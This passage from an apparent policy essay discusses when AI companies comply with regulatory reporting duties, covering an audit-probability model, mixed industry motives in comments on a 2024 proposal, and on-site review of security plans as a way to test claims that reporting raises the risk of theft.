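In Laube and Böhme's main model, a duty to report fails without audits whenever reporting costs a firm anything, because the firm does better by staying silent. For firms to report, the chance of an audit has to be at least the cost of reporting divided by the sum of that cost and the penalty. If the penalty were twice the cost of reporting, the regulator would have to audit at least one firm in three. Anthropic's report to the State Department is a reason to doubt that companies always behave this way. A company may also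 report to protect its reputation or its relations with the government, though it would be risky to assume that every company will.

### Secrecy as a way to avoid oversight

A company that wants less oversight has a reason to exaggerate the danger of theft. MIRI warned Commerce about sensitivity being used as an excuse, though it did not accuse any particular company.

The industry's comments on the 2024 proposal suggest mixed motives. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce spent most of its letter on the work quarterly reports would involve and raised security in a short final point. SIIA also asked for fewer reports, but its warning about email was correct whether or not its members wanted less paperwork.

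Regulators can test a company's claim that reporting raises the risk of theft by offering to read its security plan on its premises instead of collecting a copy. A company concerned mainly about theft should usually welcome that offer. One that refuses every arrangement under which an official could see the plan is probably trying to avoid oversight as well as theft.
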